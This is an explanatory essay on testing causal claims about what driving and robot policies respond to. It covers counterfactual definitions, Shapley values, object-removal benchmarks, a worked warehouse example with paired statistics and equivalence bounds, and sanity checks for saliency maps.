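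Even so, the definition counts too many things as causes. Suppose a barrier closes a side road, and our car drives past. If a lorry had been coming out of the side road, the barrier would have allowed our car to drive on. The barrier therefore counts as a cause of the car driving on, although no lorry was coming. Halpern's example is an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody poisoned.

His modified definition only allows us to hold other things at the values they actually had. X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if both occurred and there is some alternative value x′, and some set of other variables W with actual values w, such that

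[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

The arrows mean setting a variable from outside, and ¬φ means that the outcome does not occur. X can be a group of variables, but it must not include unnecessary ones.

By this definition, car A alone does not cause the stop at the T-junction, because B was actually there and must stay in the scene when we test A alone. Removing both cars does change the outcome, so the pair is a cause and each car is part of it. The barrier isn't a cause by itself either, but the barrier and the absence of a lorry together are. Each of the two slow cars is a cause by itself.

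Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things we have to change before the outcome depends on the supposed cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. At the T-junction, we have to remove one other car, so each car has a responsibility of 1/2. If there were five such cars, each would have a responsibility of 1/5. Each of the two slow cars has a responsibility of 1.

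Another approach is to average over all combinations of objects. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, do this for the features that an agent observes. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players:

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

There are n objects, C runs over every group that leaves out object i, and v(C) is the outcome when only the objects in C are present. (The symbol φ_i here is a number, not an outcome.) The formula amounts to adding the objects in a random order and averaging how much the outcome changes when object i arrives. The shares always add up to the total effect of all the objects. With only two objects, it becomes

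φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

where ∅ is the empty road. The left bracket is the effect of adding A to the empty road, and the right bracket is the effect of removing A from the full scene. The Shapley value is thus the average of the two tests that Lusvarghi and colleagues contrast.

| Test or definition | T-junction: does the car stop? | Two slow cars: does the car slow down? |
|---|---|---|
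| Removing one car (but-for test) | Neither matters | Both matter |
| Adding one car to an empty road | Both matter | Neither matters |
| Original Halpern-Pearl definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's modified definition | Each is part of a cause | Each is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley values are nonzero for every car in both scenes, but they don't distinguish redundant causes from joint ones. The quantity v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) does, because it is −1 at the T-junction and +1 for the slow cars. With two objects, reporting the results of removal and addition separately is even simpler.

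Testing every combination of objects becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. Lusvarghi and colleagues mention that a car may detect up to 30 objects with its own sensors, which makes over a billion possible groups. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, therefore sample combinations at random and average the results, instead of searching for one combination that reveals a dependence. This is much faster, but it can miss a dependence that shows up only in rare combinations. For policies that take images as input, most combinations also require several erasures in the same frame, which makes artefacts more likely.

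### Finding redundant causes in a picture

White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, use both removal and addition tests. They take a chest X-ray that a network classifies as diseased, use a generator to produce a healthy version of it, and divide both pictures into the same regions. The removal tests put healthy regions into the diseased picture, and the addition tests put diseased regions into the healthy one.

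In one example from White and colleagues, four regions had to be replaced before the network classified the X-ray as healthy. But they also fitted a formula to the network's answers, and it implies that two of these regions would each be enough on their own to make the healthy picture count as diseased. The formula starts at −4.9, adds a weight for every diseased region, and converts the total into a probability of disease. With no diseased regions, the probability is about 1%. Adding a single region with a weight of 11.7 raises the total to 6.8 and the probability to over 99%.

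Another diseased region can then hardly raise the probability further. Methods that assume each region adds a fixed amount to the probability therefore do poorly with redundant causes.

White and colleagues identify the sufficient regions from their formula, which only approximates the network, so one should also run the network on the healthy picture with just one diseased region. Their claim that either region guarantees the result whatever happens elsewhere in the picture is true only if no other region has a negative weight large enough to cancel its effect.

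The same approach could work for the T-junction. A researcher would use a generator to draw the junction without traffic and then paste in one car at a time. Each of these pictures would also need a sham version, such as one with the car pasted where it can't obstruct the turn.

### What "directly" can mean

An object can also influence a choice through another object. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, the van ahead brakes, and our car brakes because of the van. If we rerun the scene in a simulator without the pedestrian, the van keeps going and our car doesn't brake. If we instead erase the pedestrian from one frame, the van's brake lights are still on and our car still brakes. Both results are correct, because our car's braking depends on the pedestrian, but only through the van.

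A direct effect can be defined as the effect of changing an object while everything between that object and the agent's choice keeps the value it actually had. Editing a single frame automatically holds other road users fixed in this way. This is an advantage for finding out what the policy responds to, but a drawback for finding out what would have happened on the road. Lusvarghi and colleagues do something similar when they add a vehicle alone to an empty road. They take its predicted movement from a simulation that includes the other traffic, so a vehicle that waits for another one still waits when the other is absent.

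Holding some facts fixed can also reveal a dependence that the but-for test misses. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and is turned down. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her, and with a better score she would still have been rejected as a woman. Neither her gender nor her credit score therefore passes the but-for test. But if we change her gender and hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, she gets the loan, which correctly identifies her gender as the cause.

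Similarly, suppose a car brakes for a cyclist, and a parked taxi would have pulled out if the cyclist had not been there. If a simulator reruns the scene without the cyclist, the taxi pulls out and the car brakes for it, so the cyclist may seem to have made no difference. Erasing the cyclist from a single frame leaves the taxi parked, so the car's response to the cyclist becomes visible.

Memory raises the same issue. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, and a policy that remembers earlier frames slows down. The policy's choice depends on the pedestrian but not directly on the current image. The pedestrian isn't visible in the current frame, so no edit to that frame can reveal the dependence, but erasing the pedestrian from earlier frames can. Researchers should say which frames they edited and whether they recalculated the policy's memory or kept it as it was.

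### Removal as the reference in 80,000 scenes

In their November 2026 study, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use removal to check whether attention weights show which objects influence a driving model. The model, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of nearby objects with their positions and sizes, and predicts a path and a speed. The researchers took more than 80,000 simulated scenes, removed each object in turn and calculated its relevance as

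R = max(Δv / 2.0, ADE / 1.5)

Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second, and ADE is the average distance in metres between the planned paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1.

The numbers 2.0 and 1.5 are *noise floors*, which indicate how much the output varies when nothing relevant has changed. PlanT's plan changes slightly when the same objects appear in a different order in its list. The researchers set each noise floor so that 99% of these changes fall below it.

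Measuring the noise is clearly better than treating every change as an effect, as Lusvarghi and colleagues did in June when they labelled any object with an ADE above 0 as relevant. But these noise floors are so high that a vehicle that makes PlanT plan to go 1.9 metres per second (almost 7 kilometres per hour) slower counts as irrelevant if the path stays the same. Averaging the plans over several orderings, with and without the object, would reduce the noise and make smaller effects detectable.

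Some irrelevant objects will also pass by chance. If removing an irrelevant object disturbs the plan as much as reordering the list does, the change in the plan has up to a 2% chance of exceeding at least one of the two noise floors. In a scene with 20 such objects, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as a third.

The researchers compared three ways of calculating an attention score for each object. None reliably picked out the relevant objects. The table shows the results for the method that adds up attention weights from all parts of the network.

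| Type of road | Relevant objects found, if there was one | Relevant objects found, if there were two | Share of picks that were relevant, if it picked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane each way, straight | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane each way, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The method can't achieve all these figures at once, because the researchers used a lenient threshold to measure how many relevant objects it finds and a strict one to measure the share of its picks that are correct. They attribute many of the errors to its tendency to pick whatever is directly ahead, even if that is a vehicle driving fast enough not to matter.

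Redundant cars could account for some of the apparent errors. Under this reference, both approaching cars at the T-junction count as irrelevant, although the same two researchers had used that scene earlier in the year to argue against removal. If attention picks both, that counts as two mistakes. The share of correct picks may therefore be too low, particularly at junctions, where several vehicles often block the same turn. The November study does not mention this problem.

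However, redundancy can't explain why attention missed relevant objects, because it can only make the removal test miss causes, not report false ones. The figures for two relevant objects also exclude purely redundant pairs, since removal would have marked neither car as relevant. They include joint causes, like the two slow cars, and objects that each have a separate effect. Attention found about half of these objects, and of the two slow cars it found only the one in the agent's own lane.

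The researchers could also remove objects in pairs to find out how common redundancy is. If removing two cars together changes the plan but removing either one does not, the two cars are redundant. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs, so testing every pair would be manageable for a sample of the 80,000 scenes. If three cars each block the same turn, this test would miss their redundancy, because the plan would change only when all three were removed together.

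### One action or the whole run

Two causes can be redundant at one moment but not over a longer period. Suppose one of the two cars approaching the T-junction passes after two seconds and the other after six. Without the later one, our car still has to stop, but it can turn four seconds sooner. Its behaviour therefore depends on the later car if we look at the whole manoeuvre, but not if we look only at the decision to stop.

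Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, meaning its choice of action in a given situation, from the outcomes of its actions, such as the reward it collects, and from predictions of those outcomes. An edit can greatly affect one of these and barely affect another. Most image-edit tests measure only the effect on behaviour.

In a *closed loop*, the agent keeps acting after the edit, and its actions affect what it sees next. Kim and Park use this setup in their robot experiments. They divide a successful run into phases at points where the robot's movements change markedly. The robot's inputs in each phase are a fixed camera, a wrist camera, measurements of its own position, and the written instruction. Kim and Park run the task with various combinations of these inputs replaced, then calculate a Shapley value for each input in each phase, with success as the outcome. They use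 128 random orders instead of every combination.

They checked the resulting ranking by replacing the top one to five inputs and measuring how much success fell. They also kept only those inputs and measured how much success returned. The table gives scores summarised over all five input counts, where higher is better.

| How the inputs were ranked | Success lost when the top inputs were replaced | Success regained when only the top inputs were kept |
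|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, whole run | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one input at a time, whole run | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| At random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking inputs by the immediate change in the action worked much better than chance, but worse than ranking them by Shapley values. This comparison favours the Shapley values, because the researchers used success both to calculate them and to judge the rankings. It still shows that the inputs that most affect the next movement are not always those the robot needs to complete its task.

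Replacing one input at a time worked almost as well as the Shapley values in the first column but much worse in the second. Redundancy could explain this, because when two inputs supply the same information, each looks unimportant even though the robot needs one of them. But all the scores in the second column are low, so even the best ranking seldom identified a small set of inputs that was enough for success.

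Kim and Park also looked for redundancy directly, by averaging v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) over many combinations of the other inputs. About 31% of pairs of inputs from different phases had a negative value. They then retested selected pairs with new combinations. Pairs that had looked like joint causes averaged +0.182, those that had looked redundant averaged −0.066, and control pairs averaged +0.006. The evidence is therefore stronger for joint causes than for redundant ones.

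Closed-loop results also depend on what counts as recovery. After an early input was replaced, a later one could bring the arm back towards its original path or help the robot complete the task. In the redundant pairs that could be tested, the later input compensated for the lost success 81.3% of the time, but the arm returned towards its path only 22.9% of the time. In the control pairs, the later input compensated for the lost success only 18.8% of the time, but the arm returned towards its path half the time. The redundant pairs therefore recovered more often than the control pairs when measured by task success, but less often when measured by path.

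These experiments replace whole inputs rather than single objects, so they can't show that a robot acted because of an obstacle. To test that, a researcher could erase the obstacle from every frame of a phase and let the robot continue. The edit would have to follow the obstacle as the robot's view changes, which is much easier in a simulator than on real video.

### Cardboard boxes in front of a robot

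Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, built counterfactual scenes in a real room. Their small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, uses a laser scanner instead of a camera to measure distances in 180 directions. A search program places imaginary circles and rectangles around the robot, calculates what the scanner would measure, and looks for an arrangement that makes the policy choose a specified action.

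In one case, the robot had a free path to its goal, and Remman and Lekkas searched for scenes that would make it reverse. The scenes they show all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they put a cardboard box in a similar position, the robot began by reversing, as predicted.

They then tried to make the robot crash. They put a large box in front of it, which made it reverse, and searched for a scene in which it would drive forward. Oddly, the search suggested adding more obstacles in front. They placed a small box slightly to the right of the large one, and the robot started to move forward. It then manoeuvred back and forth a little, turned right and drove around both boxes without crashing.

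The counterfactual scene correctly predicted the robot's first action but poorly predicted its overall behaviour. Someone who saw only the scene and that action might have concluded that the extra box made the robot reckless. The policy had no memory, so the robot's behaviour must have changed because its scanner's measurements changed as it moved. Remman and Lekkas recognize this as a general limitation of counterfactual explanations for agents that act step by step. They describe only one run for each arrangement of boxes, so we don't know how reliably the robot would repeat either manoeuvre.

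Their last case uses simulated measurements. The policy turned left when a box was 2.5 metres ahead, and they generated 100 scenes in which it would turn right instead. All 100 had an obstacle only on the left. This shows what would be enough to make the robot turn right, but not why it prefers the left.

### Hazards placed in a car's path

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) adds a hazard to recordings of real traffic. The hazard is a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car, placed at a point that the recorded vehicle reached between 0.5 and 2 seconds later. The object appears in every camera view and earlier frame that should show it, and only the pixels of the object and its shadow change.

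They then compare the path that a model plans for the edited scene, y_E, with its path for the original scene, y_O. They score both paths in the edited scene, S_E:

ΔP = P(y_E; S_E) − P(y_O; S_E)

P is the percentage of planned paths that stay on the road and avoid any collision that would be the car's fault. Since y_O is the path the model would take if it ignored the hazard, ΔP measures how much the model's reaction to the hazard improves safety. The table gives ΔP in percentage points for 3,228 scenes where the car would reach the hazard in 2 seconds.

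| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.71 | 17.63 | 28.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.36 | 12.33 | 22.43 |
| AutoVLA | 0.90 | 0.96 | 3.26 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.89 |
| DriveWAM | 0.09 | 2.08 | 5.61 |
| SimWAM | 0.22 | 0.71 | 2.26 |

The Alpamayo models had an unfamiliar camera arrangement in these scenes. They did better on recordings like their training data, but even in the best case 62% of the planned paths were unsafe.

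When a crossing pedestrian was added, 34.9% of AutoVLA's paths moved by less than 5 centimetres on average. The rest moved further, although some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. If any change beyond that variation counts as dependence, AutoVLA's path may often depend on the pedestrian, but the change almost never prevents a collision. Saying that a car "reacts to pedestrians" is therefore not very informative without saying how much it reacts and whether that is enough to avoid a collision.

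The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, so a pedestrian can influence the path directly through the image or indirectly through the text. For inserted pedestrians, the text usually said that the car should slow down or stop, but the planned path usually did not include enough braking. Theodoridis and colleagues separated the two routes by combining the image from one version of a scene with the text from the other. Having the object in the image improved safety more than having it only in the text. When the object was in the image, text that accounted for it improved safety further.

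Unnatural edits can't fully explain the models' weak reactions. The inserted objects were not fully photorealistic, which might have kept the models from recognizing them, but a standard object detector found 99.3% of them. The researchers also tested three of the models on unedited pictures of real stationary vehicles, changing only the driving speed they gave the models. None of the planned paths was safe when a collision was at most 1 second away. At 1.5 seconds, no more than 1% were safe, although fairly moderate braking would have been enough.

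Theodoridis and colleagues trained ReCogDrive on edited scenes to brake for inserted hazards. They included an equal number of scenes where the inserted object was off the car's path and the model should drive normally. The off-path scenes work much like sham edits, because they keep the model from learning to brake at any sign of editing. This training raised ΔP, averaged over all hazards and distances, from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. It also raised the share of safe paths in real pictures of stationary vehicles from 6.8% to 54.2%.

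The benchmark scores only one planned path per scene, whereas a car on the road keeps replanning as it approaches a hazard. A model that brakes gently at first and harder a moment later would look worse on the benchmark than it is. This matters more when the hazard is 2 seconds away than when it is half a second away, which leaves hardly any time for a later plan to make up for a weak first one.

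## A complete test of one claim, worked through

In this example, the robot and all figures are invented. A small warehouse robot with a camera approaches a cardboard box and turns left. Yellow floor tape lies beside the box, as it usually does in this warehouse. Someone erases the box and the area around it, including the tape, from the camera image, and the robot drives straight on. They conclude that "the robot turned left because of the box", although the edit removed the tape too.

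### Before the first run

The researcher first restates the claim about one turn as a claim about a type of scene: when a box is ahead with tape beside it, removing only the box makes left turns less frequent. They also define a left turn, for example as a change of heading of at least 15 degrees to the left within two seconds.

This version predicts the direction of the effect. If the robot turned left *more* often without the box, its behaviour would depend on the box, but the claim would still be wrong.

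The researcher also sets the smallest effect that matters, here a change of 0.10 in the left-turn rate, or 20 scenes in 200. The template that Atrey and colleagues proposed for testable claims includes a concept, a representation and a behaviour, but not the size of the effect. Without a size, a researcher can make almost any result fit the claim. After finding an effect of 0.04, they can say that 0.03 was already important, or that anything below 0.20 is trivial. The right threshold depends on the purpose, and a safety engineer might choose a much smaller one.

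### Four versions of every scene

The researcher takes 200 scenes from separate runs in a simulator and renders each one with both the box and the tape, with only the tape, with only the box, and with neither. The robot's position and speed and the lighting stay the same in all four versions. If the policy samples its actions, the four versions should also use the same random seed. Manalu and colleagues pair their driving comparisons by scene and seed, and Agrawal and colleagues start every version of a robot test from the same random noise.

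Two agents, A and B, turn left at these rates:

| Version of the scene | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Box and tape | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tape only | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Box only | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Erasing the box and the tape together lowers the rate by 0.57 for agent A and 0.60 for agent B. Someone who made only this edit would think that the two agents work the same way and that B depends slightly more on the box.

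An experiment that includes every combination of two factors has a *crossed design*. It allows the researcher to calculate the effect of the box with the tape present and with the tape absent, then average the two:

box effect = ½ [(box and tape − tape only) + (box only − neither)]

For agent A, this is ½ [(0.90 − 0.35) + (0.88 − 0.33)] = 0.55. For agent B, it is ½ [(0.90 − 0.86) + (0.34 − 0.30)] = 0.04. The same calculation for the tape gives 0.02 for A and 0.56 for B. Agent A turns left because of the box, while agent B uses the tape as a proxy cue.

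*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states the ideal as an equation:

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

Here a is the action, u is the feature that should determine it, and v is a feature that merely accompanies u. If u is the box and v is the tape, agent A nearly satisfies the condition, because its left-turn rate hardly changes with the tape (0.90 against 0.88, and 0.35 against 0.33). Agent B is far from satisfying it (0.90 against 0.34). This difference would be hard to see in warehouse recordings, because they contain few boxes without tape.

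The researcher should also report the two effects that make up the average, one measured with the tape present and one without it. In this example they are equal, but if either the box or the tape alone were enough to make the robot turn, removing the box would have little effect with the tape present and a large effect without it.

With only the tape, Agent B still turns left at a rate of 0.86, nearly as often as before, as one would expect if it steers by the tape. A low rate with only the box could mean that the unfamiliar scene confused the robot, but the scene with only the tape is also unusual and barely lowered the rate.

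### Putting an interval around the effect

Another 200 scenes would give slightly different rates, so the researcher needs to know how precise these estimates of the effects are. Each scene appears both with and without the box, so the researcher can count the scenes in which the agent's choice changed. The counts below compare the version with the box and tape to the version with only the tape.

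| What the robot did | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Turned left in both versions | 66 | 166 |
| Turned left only with the box | 114 | 14 |
| Turned left only without the box | 4 | 6 |
| Turned left in neither | 16 | 14 |

Let b be the number of scenes in which the left turn disappears, c the number in which one appears, and n the number of scenes. The effect D and its standard error SE, which measures how much D would typically vary between samples of scenes, are

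D = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

A 95% interval runs from D − 1.96 SE to D + 1.96 SE. For agent A, D = 110/200 = 0.55 and SE = √57.5 / 200 = 0.038, so the effect is 0.55 ± 0.07. For agent B, D = 8/200 = 0.04 and SE = √19.68 / 200 = 0.022, which gives 0.04 ± 0.04.

Agent A's whole interval, from 0.48 to 0.62, lies above the 0.10 threshold set in advance, which supports the claim and shows that the effect is large.

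Pairing the scenes matters for agent B. If the researcher had used 200 scenes with the box and 200 different scenes without it, the same rates would have given 0.04 ± 0.06. The upper end of that interval is just over 0.10, so they could not have ruled out an effect large enough to matter.

The formula assumes that the scenes are independent. Two hundred successive frames from one run are nearly the same scene repeated, so the interval would be much too narrow. If several scenes come from each run, the researcher should calculate the uncertainty from the differences between runs.

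Even if an agent clearly responds to boxes, the original claim that it turned left because of the box may be false for a single turn. Agent A turned left in 180 scenes with box and tape, but in 66 of them it also turned left without the box, perhaps because its route led that way. To judge one turn, the researcher has to compare the agent's choices in that scene's own pair and repeat the comparison with several seeds.

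### When the effect is small enough to ignore

Agent B's interval runs from about −0.004 to 0.084. It lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10, the *equivalence bounds* set by the smallest effect that matters, which supports calling the effect negligible. The interval also includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant, and an exact test on the 14 and 6 changed scenes gives a p-value of 0.12. The lack of significance alone does not show that the robot ignores the box.

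Suppose instead that there are only 20 scenes, and that the left turn disappears in five of them and a new one appears in one. The effect is 0.20, with a p-value of 0.22, so it is not significant either. But the interval is 0.20 ± 0.22, so the experiment is too small to tell whether the box has no effect or changes the robot's choice in 40% of scenes.

A very large experiment can make a negligible effect statistically significant. With 2,000 scenes and the same rates, agent B's effect would be 0.04 ± 0.01, which is still negligible by the standard the researcher chose. The box would influence the robot, but too little to explain its left turns.

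Manalu and colleagues also tested ORION, a driving model that answers questions about the scene before it plans a path. Changing the meaning of its stated decision moved the path 0.018 metres less, on average, than paraphrasing the text did. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 2.41 metres. They call the first two edits indistinguishable, and the averages do suggest that the content of the decision has little effect on the path. But their table gives no intervals, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the data rule out.

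### Subtracting the effect of the edit itself

Unlike the simulator, which can delete the box cleanly, an inpainting tool may leave traces, so an experiment on edited images also needs sham edits to separate the effect of the box's absence from the effect of editing. Suppose the researcher uses such a tool to erase only the box from the 200 images with box and tape, and agent B's left-turn rate falls from 0.90 to 0.76, a drop of 0.14. They then use the same tool on the original images to edit a patch of bare floor of the same size and shape, about as close to the robot's route. The rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, a drop of 0.10 with the box still in the image.

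Subtracting the second drop from the first gives

(0.90 − 0.76) − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04

The rate for the original images cancels out, so the researcher can compare the sham-edited and box-erased images directly with the same paired formula. If 16 scenes have a left turn only after the sham edit and 8 only after the box is erased, the effect is 0.04 ± 0.05. The upper end of the interval is just under 0.09, so the result again supports "negligible".

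The subtraction assumes that both edits disturb the robot equally, so the researcher should average several sham edits per scene and try more than one fill. If one fill gives an effect of 0.04 and another gives 0.30, the result depends on the fill, and the researcher should not report either number as the effect of the box.

### Picking the largest of many effects

The researcher named the box in advance. People often erase each object instead and report the one with the largest effect, but one object will show the largest effect even if the robot ignores them all.

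Suppose there are 20 objects and none of them matters. If the researcher tests each one at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The largest measured effect will also tend to overstate the true effect. If removing an irrelevant object changes the robot's choice in about 10% of scenes, equally often in each direction, the largest of 20 measured effects will typically be about 0.04 with 200 scenes. With 20 scenes it will be about 0.13, which is above the threshold of 0.10 even though every true effect is zero.

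One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with 0.05 × i / 20. It accepts every result up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its limit. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the accepted findings will be false. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses this correction when comparing explanation methods across models of different sizes.

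The correction reduces false findings, but it doesn't lower the estimate for the object with the largest effect. To get an unbiased estimate, the researcher should choose the object on one set of scenes and measure its effect on another. If the tape has the largest effect in the first 100 scenes, they can run the crossed design on 200 new ones. The tennis racket that shifted a driving model's path more than any other object is a good candidate for this kind of retest.

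The choice of scenes can also distort a result. To test whether their masking score is stable, Zhang and colleagues added noise to entire images and kept the 200 episodes (5%) in which the robot's action changed least. They then added noise only to the background of these episodes. The maps from their masking score stayed almost the same, with a similarity of 0.995 out of 1, compared with 0.959 for attention maps. But they calculate the score from changes in the action, so keeping the episodes with the smallest changes may have given it an advantage.

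### Testing an explanation method on agents with a known answer

The crossed design tests whether the robot's choice depends on the box. A researcher who first suspected this because of a saliency map or a generated scene may also want to know whether that method can be trusted. They can test the method on agents they have trained so that they control what the agents' choices depend on, as in the experiments with hint pixels and with the agent that couldn't see its own ship.

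For the warehouse, researchers could train one agent on scenes where the correct turn depends on the box and the tape is placed at random, and a second agent on scenes with the two objects' roles swapped. They would use the crossed design to check that training had worked. Then they would give both agents the same image, containing the box and the tape, and apply the explanation method. A good method should point to the box for the first agent and the tape for the second.

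*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a similar test with image classifiers. Each picture contained more than one object, and the researchers trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the answer.

Other planted cues gave much less encouraging results. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of prepubescent children. To confirm that a network had learned to use the tag, they added it to images of other classes. They kept networks whose predictions then switched to the tagged class more than 85% of the time, and compared them with normal networks whose predictions did so less than 10% of the time.

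They then measured how closely each network's saliency maps resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. On photographs of dogs, simple gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 for networks that used the tag and 0.76 for normal networks. The maps therefore highlighted the tag at least as strongly for networks that did not use it, so someone looking for a shortcut would have concluded that both kinds of network used one.

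The outcomes may differ because the normal networks had probably never seen a tag in training, so the tag may have disturbed them without determining their answer. In the test with shapes and digits, the networks had learned to ignore the irrelevant object. The warehouse test should therefore include tape in both agents' training, and the researcher should apply the method to agents that don't use the cue as well as those that do.

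Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people and asked whether they would recommend the network for use. People who had not been warned about possible false cues did not reliably reject the faulty networks with any of the explanation methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may detect such cues even when nobody knows what to look for.

Planted cues are usually simple and strong, so a method that finds a bright tag may still miss a subtle influence that overlaps with others. But planting a cue need not make the model unusual in other ways. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), a hidden trigger could completely change a classifier's answer, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly.

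### Scrambling the agent's weights

An easier check is to replace the agent's learned weights with random numbers and make the map again. This erases what the agent learned about boxes and tape. If the map still looks the same, it reflects the picture and not the agent's reasons. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test and showed that some methods produce convincing maps that hardly depend on the model.

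This still happens. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image classifier and compared the maps before and after. For SplitLRP, one of the paper's own methods, the ranking of pixels by importance was virtually unchanged, with a correlation of about 1.00.

Huber and colleagues also used this check in their benchmark of saliency maps for Atari agents. They scrambled the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. Of the five methods, only the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues failed. Scrambling the output layer changed its maps little, although that layer has the most direct influence on the action.

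Huber and colleagues also traced this result to how they measured changes in the output. When they measured only the change in the chosen action's score, instead of the changes in all the scores, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made little difference. The robot's map should therefore show how much each edit changes the preference for turning left, rather than how much it changes the output overall.

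However, passing the test proves little. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that maps of pure noise pass easily because they differ from one run to the next. Any method that fails should be discarded, but we still need evidence that the remaining methods find the right object.

The researcher can also run the box experiment itself on several agents with scrambled weights. One of them might react to large brown shapes by chance, but on average the box should not make these agents turn left. If it does, the experiment may be rendering the scenes or counting the turns incorrectly.

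### Benchmarks that rank explanation methods

The table gives fuller results from the test in which Huber and colleagues gradually uncovered a hidden image. It compares the best method for each game with maps made at random. Higher scores are better.

| Game | Black fill: best method | Black fill: random maps | Noise fill: best method | Noise fill: random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 (SARFA) | 0.06 | −0.01 (RISE) | −0.22 |
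| Breakout | 0.71 (LIME) | 0.07 | 0.85 (RISE) | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 (SARFA) | 0.16 | 0.38 (blurring) | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 (SARFA) | 0.13 | 0.87 (LIME) | 0.89 |

The best method beats random maps in every game with black fill, but random maps are ahead by 0.02 in two games with noise. These are better described as ties, because results vary between states with standard deviations of about 1.2 in Frostbite and 4 in Space Invaders. The "best method" columns also show the highest of seven scores per game, which biases the comparison slightly in the methods' favor.

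The methods did better when they used the same kind of fill as the test. In these results, SARFA had covered patches in black. When Huber and colleagues switched it to noise, its score on the Pac-Man test with noise fill rose from −0.74 to 1.12, but its scores on tests with black fill dropped to about the level of random maps. A map made by blacking out parts of the warehouse may therefore mainly show how the robot reacts to black patches.

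In newer benchmarks, too, the ranking of methods depends on the test. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) used computer-drawn birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. They could remove a part and show exactly what was behind it, and the training data included birds with missing parts, so the edited pictures were familiar to the network. They defined a part's true importance as the change in the network's output when they removed it.

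On black-and-white versions of these birds, LIME was the worst of six methods at matching the true distribution of importance, scoring 0.29 out of 1, though the best method scored only 0.38. But LIME was the best at separating important pixels from randomly chosen ones, scoring 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. None of the nine methods tested was consistently accurate across images, time series and tables of numbers.

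Gradient maps scored 0.98 on tables of numbers, but this result looks better than it is. The researchers defined importance there as the effect of lowering an input by one small step, which is almost the same thing a gradient measures. For images, they measured importance by removing one part at a time. If two parts are redundant, removing either one has little effect, so both would score as unimportant.

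For robots, Agrawal and colleagues found that the better method depends on whether the test measures only the next planned actions or lets the robot keep acting. They compared their own maps with those from an attention-based method called AGVP on 50 simulated tasks. Hiding the highest-ranked 20% of the image changed the next planned actions slightly more with AGVP's ranking (15.12) than with their own (14.75). When the robot kept acting with the highest-ranked 10% hidden, it succeeded in 18.8% of attempts with their own ranking and 35.4% with the better version of AGVP, compared with 65.8% when a random 10% was hidden.

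Their method therefore found regions that the robot needed to complete its task, even though AGVP's regions had a slightly larger immediate effect. But they had tuned their method on this kind of continuing test, using other random seeds, and left AGVP at its published settings, which may explain part of the gap. On another set of tasks, hiding 10% of the image did more damage with AGVP's ranking than with theirs.

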